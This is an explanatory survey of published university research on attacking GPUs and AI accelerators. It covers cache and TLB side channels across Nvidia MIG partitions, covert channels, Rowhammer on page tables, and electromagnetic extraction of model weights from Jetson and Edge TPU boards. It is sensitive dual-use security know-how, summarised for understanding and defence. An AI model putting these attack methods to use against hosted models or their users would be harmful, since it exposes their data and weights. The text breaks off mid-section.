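# University security research on GPUs and AI accelerators

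## How GPUs work and who might attack them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs began as hardware for drawing images, but they now do most of the work of training AI models and running them once trained, which is called inference. AI accelerator is a broader term for any chip built or mainly used for AI calculations, including Google's TPUs. University researchers study the security of these chips by attacking them. They measure what information leaks from one customer's program to another's, flip bits in the chips' memory, reverse-engineer the vendors' low-level software and test whether the vendors' security features work as promised.

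This research is relevant to companies that rent GPUs by the hour, on machines that strangers run and other customers may share. It is also relevant to people who work on international agreements about AI, some of whom want to use the chips themselves to check that everyone follows the rules. Most of the published attacks are on Nvidia GPUs, and the field has largely adopted Nvidia's terminology.

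### Inside a data-centre GPU

A GPU always runs work sent by another computer, the host. According to Nvidia's *Programming Model*, every GPU program starts on the host's CPU, which copies data to the GPU and launches functions there. One launch can start millions of threads, each running the same code on its own share of the data. The GPU distributes these threads among its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which do the calculations. Nvidia (2022) announced the H100, a data-centre GPU, as the first of its Hopper generation. The larger version of the H100 has 132 SMs, and Nvidia reports that the current Rubin GPU has 224.

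Inside an SM, threads run in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time. If the code branches and only some threads in a warp take the branch, the rest wait. A program's running time can therefore depend on the data it processes, so an attacker who can measure that time may learn something about the data.

Each SM has a small, fast L1 cache, and all the SMs share a larger L2 cache, which holds 50 MB on the H100. The GPU's main memory is larger still, with 80 GB on the H100 and up to 288 GB on Rubin. Data arrives sooner from a cache than from main memory, and a program can time the difference. When two customers' programs use the same L2 cache, each can slow the other down. Many side channels, which are unintended observable effects that let an attacker infer a secret, depend on such timing differences.

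The main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Workstation GPUs and many cheaper cloud GPUs use a type called GDDR, in separate chips on the circuit board around the processor. The big data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. HBM is much faster and much harder to reach with a probe. Rubin's HBM delivers up to 22 terabytes a second, enough to read the whole memory in about 13 milliseconds. The type of memory also matters for Rowhammer, which flips memory bits by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows of cells. Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on GPUs using cards with GDDR6.

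Ordinary programs refer to this memory by virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit translates into physical addresses using a page table. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. Memory is divided into pages of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB. Each process (a running program) has its own tree of tables, four or five levels deep. The last entry in a lookup gives the physical page and a few flags, such as whether the page is read-only and whether it is in GPU or host memory. Small caches called TLBs keep recent translations so that the GPU does not have to search the tree every time.

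A process cannot reach a page that has no entry in its page table, and this keeps customers' data apart. But the page tables are stored in the same GPU DRAM as that data. An attacker who can change an entry in their own table can point it at someone else's page. Lin and colleagues did this with Rowhammer on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out.

The driver fills in the page tables and runs on the host with the full rights of the operating system. It allocates GPU memory, submits work, and can read or change anything the GPU holds. The GPU can also read and write the host's main memory without involving the CPU. The IOMMU, a unit on the host's side, restricts which parts of main memory the GPU can reach, but it doesn't check what the GPU writes there. Some of the driver's own data has to be in those parts, and Lin and colleagues also exploited that gap.

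Finally, the GPU contains several small control processors that customers never program. They run firmware, which is low-level software digitally signed by Nvidia. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the chip and manages its resources, communicating with the driver. On Hopper and the later Blackwell generation, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts before the GSP. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP boots from read-only memory inside the GPU as soon as the power comes on, independently of the CPU. It then checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, and that piece checks the one after, in a sequence called secure boot.

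Another control processor, SEC2, has sole access to an identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture. It also appears to produce the GPU's attestation, a signed report that states the chip's identity and the firmware it is running. Nvidia's public overviews show these processors in diagrams but explain little about them, so in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) inferred what they do by intercepting their exchanges with the driver and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents.

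### Ways to share one

A large GPU is expensive and one customer often cannot keep it busy, so cloud companies have several ways of dividing it. The simplest is time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the whole chip. Nvidia's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says that programs sharing a GPU this way get no memory isolation and no fault isolation. Each process still has its own page tables, so other programs cannot directly read its data. But no program has physical memory reserved for it, and a crash in one may affect the others. A variant, the Multi-Process Service, runs several programs at once. They have separate address spaces, but Nvidia's *When to Use MPS* warns that a fatal error in one forces the others on that GPU to quit too.

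Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which arrived with the Ampere generation in 2020, divides one GPU into up to seven hardware partitions. Each partition has its own SMs, its own part of the L2 cache and its own path to memory. Nvidia tells cloud companies that with MIG "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients".

With pass-through, the cloud company assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, a computer in software that behaves as if it had its own hardware. The driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, and no other customer uses the GPU while it is assigned, though others may well be using the rest of the host.

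### A chatbot on a rented GPU

When a company rents a GPU to run a chatbot, the GPU's memory holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which a competitor would want. It also holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from each conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. Users' prompts and the model's answers also pass through the GPU.

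Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised learns the weights, the prompts or the answers. Integrity means that nobody tampers with them or with the calculation, so the answers come from the model the company loaded. Availability means that the chatbot keeps running.

How safe the chatbot is on each count depends on who is attacking it. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what they assume the attacker controls and what the defence is meant to guarantee against that attacker. For example, a company worried only about other customers on the same server can ignore attacks that require soldering. If it also distrusts the cloud provider, even perfect isolation between customers is not enough.

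### The co-tenant

A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same physical GPU or machine. Co-tenants can run any GPU code, allocate memory and measure how long operations take. They have no special rights on the host and no physical access to the hardware. A co-tenant attacking the chatbot might try to find out which model is running or how long the prompts are, or to corrupt the weights so that the answers get worse.

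Nvidia promises little protection against this attacker under time-slicing. Yet AWS, in *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, recommends time-slicing for inference services that sit idle between requests, which could easily describe the chatbot in its first months. Nvidia promises much stronger protection under MIG, and the dispute there is over what that promise covers.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied Grace Hopper, an Nvidia module that joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU. Customers on Grace Hopper receive MIG partitions inside containers, which are separate software environments on one operating system, so they share a single driver. The researchers found that the partitions also share a pool of hardware counters, and used it to leak information from one partition to another. Nvidia responded that it did not consider this a security issue because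 the leakage was coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed interconnect. The researchers replied that their attack does not need tenants to share the physical link. Customers cannot tell from the word "isolation" in a product description whether such a leak counts as a breach.

### The operator

The operator controls the host's software: the start-up firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, which creates and manages the virtual machines. The operator is usually the cloud company, but could also be a rogue employee or an intruder who has taken over the company's systems. On an ordinary rented machine, the chatbot company has no technical protection against the operator, who can read the memory of any virtual machine on the host and copy the weights from it.

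GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC), which Nvidia introduced with Hopper, is meant to defend against this attacker. It builds on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that should keep data and code safe even from the machine's operator. Recent Intel and AMD server CPUs can run a whole virtual machine in a TEE, and GPU-CC extends the protection to GPUs assigned to that virtual machine by pass-through. According to Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the host should be unable to read or alter the customer's code and data, and basic physical attacks on the connections between components should expose nothing. The GPU therefore encrypts its traffic with the CPU, switches off the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing, and gives the server's remote-management controller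 only general information about the card's health.

When Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, it offered confidential computing for individual MIG partitions as well as whole GPUs. But every mode in the 2025 white paper assigns whole GPUs, with up to eight per virtual machine. When a virtual machine has eight, data travels between them unencrypted on Hopper but encrypted on Blackwell.

In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the customer's data should also stay safe if the operator installs different firmware on the GPU, moves it from one virtual machine to another, or unplugs it and plugs it back in. The model excludes availability, because no chip can stop an operator from taking the chatbot offline by disconnecting the network or the power. The data's safety also depends on Intel's or AMD's protection of the virtual machine, which has full rights over the GPU. Anyone who breaks that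 protection gets access to the GPU as well, and Gu and colleagues cite a long series of published flaws in both companies' protections.

### The owner

The owner has physical possession of the machine and can open it. In a cloud, the owner and the operator are often the same company, but opening the case allows attacks that software control alone does not. The owner can attach instruments to the wiring and take as long as it likes, and if it has bought many GPUs, it can afford to ruin some.

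GPU-CC protects only partly against this attacker. Nvidia commits to defeating interposers, which are devices inserted between two components to record or change the signals between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention interposers on both PCIe, the usual link between CPU and GPU, and DDR, the host's main memory, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or HBM, and consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

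This limit is sensible for the chatbot company, because a cloud provider that dismantled GPUs to read one customer's prompts would risk its whole business for very little gain. The risk could be worth taking if the GPUs held the weights of a leading AI model, or if their owner were a government.

### Chip-based verification

Chip-based verification uses functions in or around AI chips to show that someone is keeping a rule or agreement on AI. For instance, two governments might agree to limit the training of very large models, and each would then want evidence about data centres that it cannot freely inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the aim as letting a regulator or treaty body confirm claims about the use of computing power without direct access to the details of the models, and lists TEEs among the means. The chatbot company wanted to keep its secrets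 from the machine's owner, but here a distant party needs to know whether it can believe a report from a chip whose owner may want to deceive it. That owner may have the resources of a state, and Nvidia never meant its commercial promise to hold against such an owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for new security hardware that all parties can inspect, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure and able to withstand state-level adversaries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted surroundings among the obstacles to confidence in chips' security features, and suggests monitoring the chips with tamper-evident cameras. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes its evidence from outside the chip, in the data that flow in and out of a cluster.

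## Side channels between programs that share a GPU

In a side channel, a co-tenant measures how much the chatbot slows down the hardware they share. It can infer secrets from those measurements without reading the chatbot's memory or getting any help from the victim. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to communicate even though isolation should prevent it. The sender deliberately disturbs something both can reach, and the receiver reads the disturbances as bits. For example, if the chatbot company installs a software library containing hidden malicious code, that code could use a covert channel to pass the company's encryption keys to a co-tenant without using the network.

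Researchers usually build a covert channel first. They control both ends, so they know which bits they sent and can count the errors. Side channels are harder to exploit because the victim isn't trying to send anything.

A GPU can also leak data in a simpler way, by failing to clear memory between programs. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw of this kind, called LeftoverLocals. Some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not erase local memory, a small, fast store beside the processing cores, when switching programs, so the next program could read what the previous one had left there. On an AMD desktop card, about 181 MB leaked for each question to a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers could reconstruct the answer. They did not find the flaw on Nvidia's GPUs. Erasing the memory fixes the flaw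 but does not prevent side-channel attacks, in which the attacker observes only the effects of processing the victim's data.

A side channel requires more than precise timing. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, found that a read from the L40's L2 cache takes between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on which streaming multiprocessor (SM) issues the read and which part of the cache holds the data. A program can use these times to identify the SM it is running on and to tell two L40s apart, but the times reveal nothing about any other program.

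### Contention

Most of the attacks rely on contention for a shared resource. The victim's use of the resource depends on something secret, and the attacker can measure that use. In a cache attack called Prime+Probe, for example, the attacker fills part of a cache with its own data, waits, and then reads the data back. If a read is slow, the victim has probably pushed that data out of the cache. By repeating this, the attacker learns which parts of the cache the victim uses and when.

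Such a pattern can reveal an encryption key. Each SM's fast memory has 32 banks, and when threads in one warp request different words from the same bank, the hardware serves them one after another. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) found that each extra word added exactly two cycles in almost every case they tested. In a common implementation of the AES-128 cipher, the addresses that the threads read depend on the key. Attackers can therefore guess one byte of the key, predict how the running time should vary if the guess is right, and check the prediction against measurements. Han and Talbot recovered a full key from these delays alone. However, they timed the encryption program directly, which a co-tenant normally can't do.

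Much of the early work on GPU side channels came from the University of California, Riverside. In 2017, Hoda Naghibijouybari, Khaled Khasawneh and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh built covert channels between programs on Nvidia GPUs, using contention for caches, calculation units and memory. The fastest carried more than 4 megabits per second. A year later, the group's *Rendered Insecure* described attacks on programs that did not cooperate with the attacker. One attack recognised the website a user was visiting with about 90% accuracy by tracking how much GPU memory the browser had allocated. Another used the GPU's performance counters to find the number of neurons in a neural network. Nvidia responded by letting administrators restrict access to the counters.

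In 2024 a team led by Zhenkai Zhang of Clemson University demonstrated Invalidate+Compare, a cache attack that needs no clock, so taking away precise clocks would not stop it. The attack uses an instruction that discards cached data without saving it to main memory. The attacker changes a value in the cache, waits, discards it, and then reads the value again. The read returns the new value if the victim had already pushed it out to main memory, and the old value if the change was still in the cache. The team used this on Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs to identify web pages and to recover what someone typed on an on-screen keyboard.

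Other attacks exploit features that save memory traffic or protect the memory. Integrated GPUs, which sit on the same chip as the CPU in many laptops, compress graphics data automatically. Plain images compress better than noisy ones, so the amount of memory traffic depends on the picture. In GPU.zip, which Yingchen Wang and colleagues made public in September 2023, a malicious web page embedded another site, and the attacker inferred that site's pixels from how long they took to draw. The researchers recovered the name of a logged-in Wikipedia user in about 30 minutes on an AMD laptop processor, with 97% of the pixels correct. The attack took 215 minutes on an Intel desktop processor. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found side channels in GDDR memory that exploit a mechanism meant to protect the memory from Rowhammer.

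### Links between GPUs

Servers for AI often contain eight GPUs joined by NVLink, which lets a program on one GPU use another GPU's memory. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes how an attacker can exploit this access on Nvidia's DGX servers. By reading memory on the victim's GPU, the attacker can fill parts of that GPU's L2 cache and so run a cache attack from a different GPU. The researchers could tell which application was running and estimate the size of a layer in a neural network. The servers had Pascal and Volta GPUs, which don't support MIG. As a defence, the researchers suggested monitoring NVLink for traffic that ordinary programs are unlikely to produce.

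*NVBleed* (2025) describes attacks on the link between GPUs. In its contention channel, a sender on one GPU transmitted 70,590 bits per second to a receiver on another by slowing the link, with an error rate of 4.78%. The researchers demonstrated their attacks on a DGX-1 server with P100 GPUs and on a Google cloud machine with eight V100s. In the side-channel attacks, the attacker and the victim shared a virtual machine, which is a serious limitation because different cloud customers usually get separate ones.

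Newer hardware should make these attacks harder. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) gives two reasons to expect this of the H100. Confidential computing may stop an attacker's process from reaching another GPU's memory at all, and the L2 cache is a quarter larger than the A100's, so the attacker has more to fill and monitor. The first would protect much better, since a larger cache only slows an attack. Links are also faster, and a program would struggle to fill Grace Hopper's 900 GB/s connection between CPU and GPU.

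### Leaks across MIG partitions

MIG defeats most attacks on caches, because programs in different partitions share no cache space. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on an H100 that one partition cannot push another's data out of the L2 cache. The Riverside covert channels of 2017 don't work across partitions either. Researchers have therefore looked for parts of the GPU that Nvidia did not partition.

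Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, were the first to find a covert channel between the partitions created by MIG, Nvidia's feature for dividing a GPU among users. They suspected the TLBs, the small caches that store recent address translations, because Nvidia's descriptions of MIG did not mention them. They altered page tables in GPU memory and watched whether the GPU used the old translation or the new one. They found that the A30 and A100 have three levels of TLB and that all partitions share the last level. A memory read took less than 850 cycles if the translation was in a TLB and usually more than 1,250 if it was not. A sender in one partition could transmit 31,000 bits per second to a receiver in another, with an error rate of about 0.2%, by pushing the receiver's translations out of the shared TLB.

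The shared TLB leaked less information when used as a side channel. In a test with 100 recordings of each of six machine-learning frameworks, the attacker could tell with 100% accuracy which one was starting up in another partition. But programs rarely use the last-level TLB after they have started, so the attacker can then observe little. Nvidia reports that it has closed this channel on Hopper.

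*Veiled Pathways*, a 2024 paper, covers the parts of the GPU outside its compute cores. The researchers built channels between MIG partitions there too, including one based on how the GPU changes its memory frequency. Programs in different partitions also share the PCIe connection to the CPU. But contention on PCIe reveals little about a chatbot whose model fits entirely in GPU memory, because little data crosses the connection while the chatbot is answering.

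Gu, Levine and colleagues then found a leak in the L2 cache, which Nvidia does partition. When they ran a nearly idle program in one partition of an H100, Nvidia's measurement tool showed tens of thousands of cache requests that the program had not made. These were memory barriers, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. A barrier issued in one partition affects the L2 cache in every partition and slows certain reads by just under 1%. An attacker can detect the slowdown with a clock, without special rights.

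This matters because, on Hopper, the driver issues barriers whenever a program launches a function on the GPU. A language model launches thousands of functions for each answer, and their timing depends on the model. From three-second recordings of that timing, a classifier picked the right model out of 20 about 94% of the time. For one small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers could also determine the exact number of tokens (words or parts of words) in answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. The H200 leaked in the same way, but the older A30 and A100 did not issue barriers when launching functions, so the attack on language models failed there. The researchers could not test MIG together with confidential computing because Nvidia had not released a driver that combines them.

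MIGraine (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, exploits page faults, the interruptions that occur when a program needs a page that is not in GPU memory. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, it works across MIG partitions even when each tenant has a separate virtual GPU.

### PAGE404

In *PAGE404*, which appeared in October 2026, Nazaraliyev and colleagues attacked a feature that Nvidia added to make its Grace Hopper module faster. The feature tries to move data that the GPU uses heavily from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. Hardware counters track how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB region of the CPU's memory. When a counter reaches 256, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the GPU accessed last into GPU memory. The researchers worked out that there are 256 counters, in eight sets of 32. When a set is full, a new region takes over an older region's counter,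 and the older region loses its count.

To find out whether MIG separates the counters, the researchers had one process access a page almost 256 times and then pause while a second process accessed several hundred other pages. When the first process resumed and made its last few accesses, the driver often failed to move the page because the second process had taken over that page's counter. The failures began when the second process accessed 360 to 380 pages, whether the two processes ran in separate MIG partitions or shared the whole GPU.

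The covert channel is a fast version of the same experiment. The sender takes over the receiver's counter to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. The receiver reads each bit by checking whether its page has moved. In tests with 10,000 random bits, the channel ran at 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second, but errors rose to about 5% because more requests were waiting for the driver.

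The second leak comes from the driver, which handles requests to move pages one at a time, so the attacker's request takes longer when the driver is busy with another program's requests. A covert channel based on these delays reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it delivered the message in only about half of the runs.

The delays were more useful as a side channel. The researchers recorded them while known programs ran in another partition and trained classifiers on the recordings. The best classifiers identified which of 25 GPU programs was running with about 94% accuracy, and did equally well with 20 language models. They also recognised 25 CPU benchmarks with up to 89% accuracy, even though the victim was not using the GPU. This was possible because memory operations on the CPU can also delay the driver. Using the counters, the researchers could distinguish ten GPU programs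 about 94% of the time, but for that test they had changed the programs to keep their data in the CPU's memory, where the counters apply.

They also estimated the combined length of a language model's prompt and answer, using 20 short prompts to Google's Gemma 3 1B. The estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average. The paper sometimes calls this combined length the prompt length, but it mostly reflects the length of the answer, because the prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens and the answers had up to 128. An error of 4.6 tokens would leave the length of the prompt itself quite uncertain.

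Nvidia could give each partition its own counters, but that requires a hardware change. Nvidia would also have to separate the tenants' work in the driver. Its virtual GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as Grace Hopper's CPU. The researchers also warn that delays might still be visible through the software that manages the virtual GPUs.

### How much information gets through

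The number of bits a channel sends per second overstates how much information arrives, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. Information theory gives the most that any error-correcting scheme could deliver. If a channel flips each bit with probability p, independently and equally often for 0s and 1s, engineers call it a binary symmetric channel. Its capacity is

capacity = rate × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

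For the slower PAGE404 channel, H(0.015) is about 0.112, so an error rate of 1.5% reduces the capacity by about 11%, and 8,500 bits per second can carry about 7,500 bits of information. For the faster one, H(0.05) is about 0.286, so 15,500 bits per second can carry about 11,100. Doubling up the counters is still worthwhile, but it raises the capacity by less than half.

These figures assume that 1s and 0s are equally likely to be misread. If one were misread more often than the other, the capacity would be somewhat higher at the same overall error rate. Lost or extra bits would usually lower it, because the receiver loses its place in the message. Nazaraliyev and colleagues counted lost and extra bits together with flipped bits, so the results are approximate. Gu, Levine and colleagues used the same formula for their memory-barrier channel, which peaked at 1,570 bits per second.

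At 7,500 bits per second, malicious code inside the chatbot could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about a thirtieth of a second. Sending the weights of a billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, would take more than three weeks. Covert channels like this are therefore a serious threat to keys and passwords but impractical for stealing a large model.

Nvidia's objection that the leakage is coarse applies better to the side channels. Across MIG partitions, researchers have learned which model is running and roughly how much it writes, but not what it writes. This could still help an attacker look for inputs known to make that model misbehave, and long prompts with short answers suggest that people are using the chatbot to summarise documents. Attackers may also be able to learn more from the PAGE404 counters than the published attacks did. An attacker could bring a shared counter close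 to 256, let the victim run, and then count how many more accesses it takes to move the page. The researchers say this would reveal, to within 5%, how often the victim accessed that memory.

### Avoiding shared GPUs

A cloud customer can avoid many of these attacks by renting a whole GPU. Cloud companies can also choose how to divide their GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they must not use the Multi-Process Service to share a GPU between customers who distrust each other. Several earlier attacks relied on this kind of sharing, which Zhang and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption.

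The same criticism applies to part of Han and Talbot's work, from November 2026. They built their covert channel under the Multi-Process Service, with the sender and the receiver on the same SM. It carried 20 megabits per second on the V100 and 44 on the H100, far more than any channel across MIG partitions. They also found that a single warp could monopolize the unit that handles memory reads and make another program's matrix multiplication up to 750 times slower on the A100. Cloud customers should rarely face this attacker, who is more relevant to a company that runs several of its own programs on one GPU and doesn't fully trust all of them.

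But renting a whole GPU does not remove every shared resource. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, gave the attacker and victim separate GPUs in the same server, with no NVLink between them. Both GPUs accessed host memory through the same memory controller. The attacker repeatedly read its own data in host memory and timed the reads, which slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to many different pages. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU. They concluded that most of the slowdown came from the IOMMU looking up addresses in host memory, though they could not observe the lookups directly.

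As a covert channel, it carried only 20 bits per second, with almost no errors. It was more useful for spying on language models that kept part of their data in host memory. The attacker could rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The attacker could also detect whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, as long as the model's refusals were shorter than its other answers. The channel worked across processes, containers and user accounts, but the researchers did not test it across separate virtual machines. Cloud companies could prevent nearly all the leakage by putting tenants on different memory controllers.

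### Laboratory noise

Defenders can also object that a laboratory has less noise than a cloud. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026) reviewed how attacks were tested in 83 side-channel papers published at leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. About 37% of the papers did not measure how noise affected the attack, and another 26% did so only in part. Only nine of the papers tested separate GPUs, so the figures mainly describe research on CPUs. The review also found that two thirds of the papers that compared their results with earlier work did so unfairly, often by comparing raw numbers from different machines. So although the TLB channel sends four times as many bits as the PAGE404 counters, this does not show that it is four times as dangerous.

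The MIG papers did test how noise from other programs affects their channels. Zhang and colleagues rented three partitions of one A100 from a commercial cloud. When the third tenant trained a neural network, their covert channel kept its speed of 31,000 bits per second. When the victim trained one, the speed fell to 25,000 and the error rate stayed below 0.5%. The memory-barrier channel suffered more, because the attacker cannot tell one tenant's barriers from another's. With two other busy tenants, its capacity fell by 41% to 51%, depending on how often they launched functions.

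Recognising a victim's program is harder on a machine the attacker hasn't practised on. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on one provider's Grace Hopper and tested it on another's, its accuracy on the 20 language models was 72%, compared with 94% on a single machine and 5% expected from guessing. Song and colleagues' full attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs. It failed against a production system built with vLLM, widely used software for serving language models, because that system sent data to host memory in short bursts.

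The attacks on answer length in *PAGE404* and *Behind Bars* also assume that the model handles one request at a time. A busy chatbot answers many users at once, so an attacker might see several answers end without knowing which prompt each belonged to. Gu, Levine and colleagues expect customers with that much traffic to rent more than a slice of a GPU. The chatbot company is therefore most exposed while it has few users, when sharing a GPU also saves it the most money.

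## Physical measurement and accelerators other than data-centre GPUs

Every attack described so far needs only a program that shares hardware with the victim, but other attacks require measuring equipment. A chip draws more current when more of its transistors switch, and the changing current produces a weak electromagnetic field. An attacker can record that field with a probe held close to the chip, or measure the power supply directly, and use either measurement to infer what the chip is processing. Researchers began using such measurements in the 1990s to extract encryption keys from smart cards.

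Attacks that rely on physical measurement require access to the hardware, so researchers have mostly studied edge devices, the small computers that run AI models inside products such as cameras and drones. Anyone can buy one of these devices and open it, even if its software prevents them from reading the model.

### From switching activity to secret numbers

A processor keeps intermediate results in registers, and overwriting a register takes energy for each bit that changes. Replacing 0110 with 0111 flips one bit, while replacing it with 1001 flips all four. The number of flipped bits is the Hamming distance between the two values. One measurement reveals very little about this number because many other transistors switch at the same time. The attacker therefore records the calculation many times with different inputs, and each recording is called a trace.

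A neural network multiplies its inputs, x, by secret weights, w, and adds up the products. The chip cannot do the whole sum in one step, so it computes a series of partial sums:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous partial sum can guess the weight wⱼ, calculate sⱼ for every trace, and predict how many bits flip when sⱼ replaces sⱼ₋₁. The attacker then checks how closely the predictions correlate with the measurements. The right guess should correlate most strongly, and it stands out more with more traces because unrelated activity averages out. Knowing that weight, the attacker can calculate the new partial sum and move on to the next weight.

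The number of traces an attacker needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation. If a noisier chip halves the correlation, the attacker needs about four times as many traces.

### Weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to extract a neural network's weights from a GPU by physical measurement. They attacked two Nvidia boards for edge devices: the Jetson Nano, whose GPU has one SM, and the Jetson Orin Nano, whose GPU has eight. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the chips with an external fan and placed an electromagnetic probe beside capacitors near the chip. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's structure and has a second, identical board on which to learn when each weight leaks.

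The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers spent ten days recording up to 20 million traces and extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. On the Orin Nano, they needed one day and at most 3 million traces, but extracted only 316 parameters, all from the first layer. The Orin Nano's network used 8-bit weights. In its deeper layers, each partial sum depends on four weights, so an attacker must test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256, unless they can make some of the inputs zero.

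Analysing the traces took five or six minutes per weight. At that rate a million weights would take about ten years, though an attacker could divide the work among many machines. The researchers could not afford to extract the whole network, but thought a well-funded company or state could.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Data tend to vary less from one input to the next as they pass through a network, which leaves an attacker less to correlate in the deeper layers. Realistic inputs help the attacker because they produce more variation there than random inputs. But the paper reports no known attack that, as of November 2026, had extracted every layer of a realistic, trained model from an edge device. The *BarraCUDA* experiment used random weights, so it did not test whether the method works on a trained model.

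Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) have since made the attack much more efficient in *Kraken*, which targets the Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the matrix multiplication in large AI models. They added up the predicted bit flips for all the threads in a warp that use the same weight, instead of predicting them for only one thread. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the Orin Nano, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 traces. By combining measurements from three moments in the calculation, they could identify one weight with about 10,000 traces.

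That attack sets some of the network's inputs to zero. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because the model first converts each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers. But the attacker may not need all the weights, because many companies adapt an openly available model by training a small set of additional weights, and only those are secret.

### Structure and inputs from Google's Edge TPU

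*BarraCUDA* assumes that the attacker already knows how many layers the network has and what kind they are. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover this structure from a Google Edge TPU, a small accelerator that does 4 trillion operations per second on about 2 watts. The researchers, from North Carolina State University, used a Coral Dev Board, which Google sells to developers. They removed its fan and heatsink and found the spot on the chip with the strongest signal.

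They then compared whole patterns of emission. For each layer, they ran about 5,500 possible configurations on the board, recorded one trace of each, and chose the configuration whose trace best matched the victim's. A layer's pattern also depends on the layers before it, which determine the size of its input, and testing every combination of just two layers would require about 30 million traces. They instead identified the first layer, fixed it in all their test networks, and then searched for the second.

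This took about three hours per layer, so the largest network tested, with 242 layers, would take a month. The average accuracy across 18 networks was 99.91%. A typical mistake was to identify a 965-node layer as having 963 nodes.

The attack recovers no weights, and the accuracy figure somewhat overstates its success because the researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess how some layers connect. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the trace does not show which two. The researchers could sometimes identify them by setting the victim's weights to zero, one layer at a time, but they did not show how to do that on a locked device.

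The data passing through an Edge TPU can leak too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to reconstruct the images that a network was processing. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to protect Edge TPUs already in use.

The best evidence that physical measurements can reveal a language model's text comes from an ordinary CPU. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, ran Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and recorded 120,750 traces. They could tell with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had just produced. For words they had not trained their classifier on, the right word was among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates 67% of the time. The conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers fixed the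 processor's clock speed and made the model give two-word answers with the sensitive word always second.

### Power gating in Intel's server CPUs

Some attacks exploit a chip's use of power without measuring it. Intel has built an AI accelerator called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) into each core of its Xeon server CPUs since the fourth generation. To save energy, the CPU turns off parts of AMX in stages when no program is using it (power gating), and turning them on again takes time.

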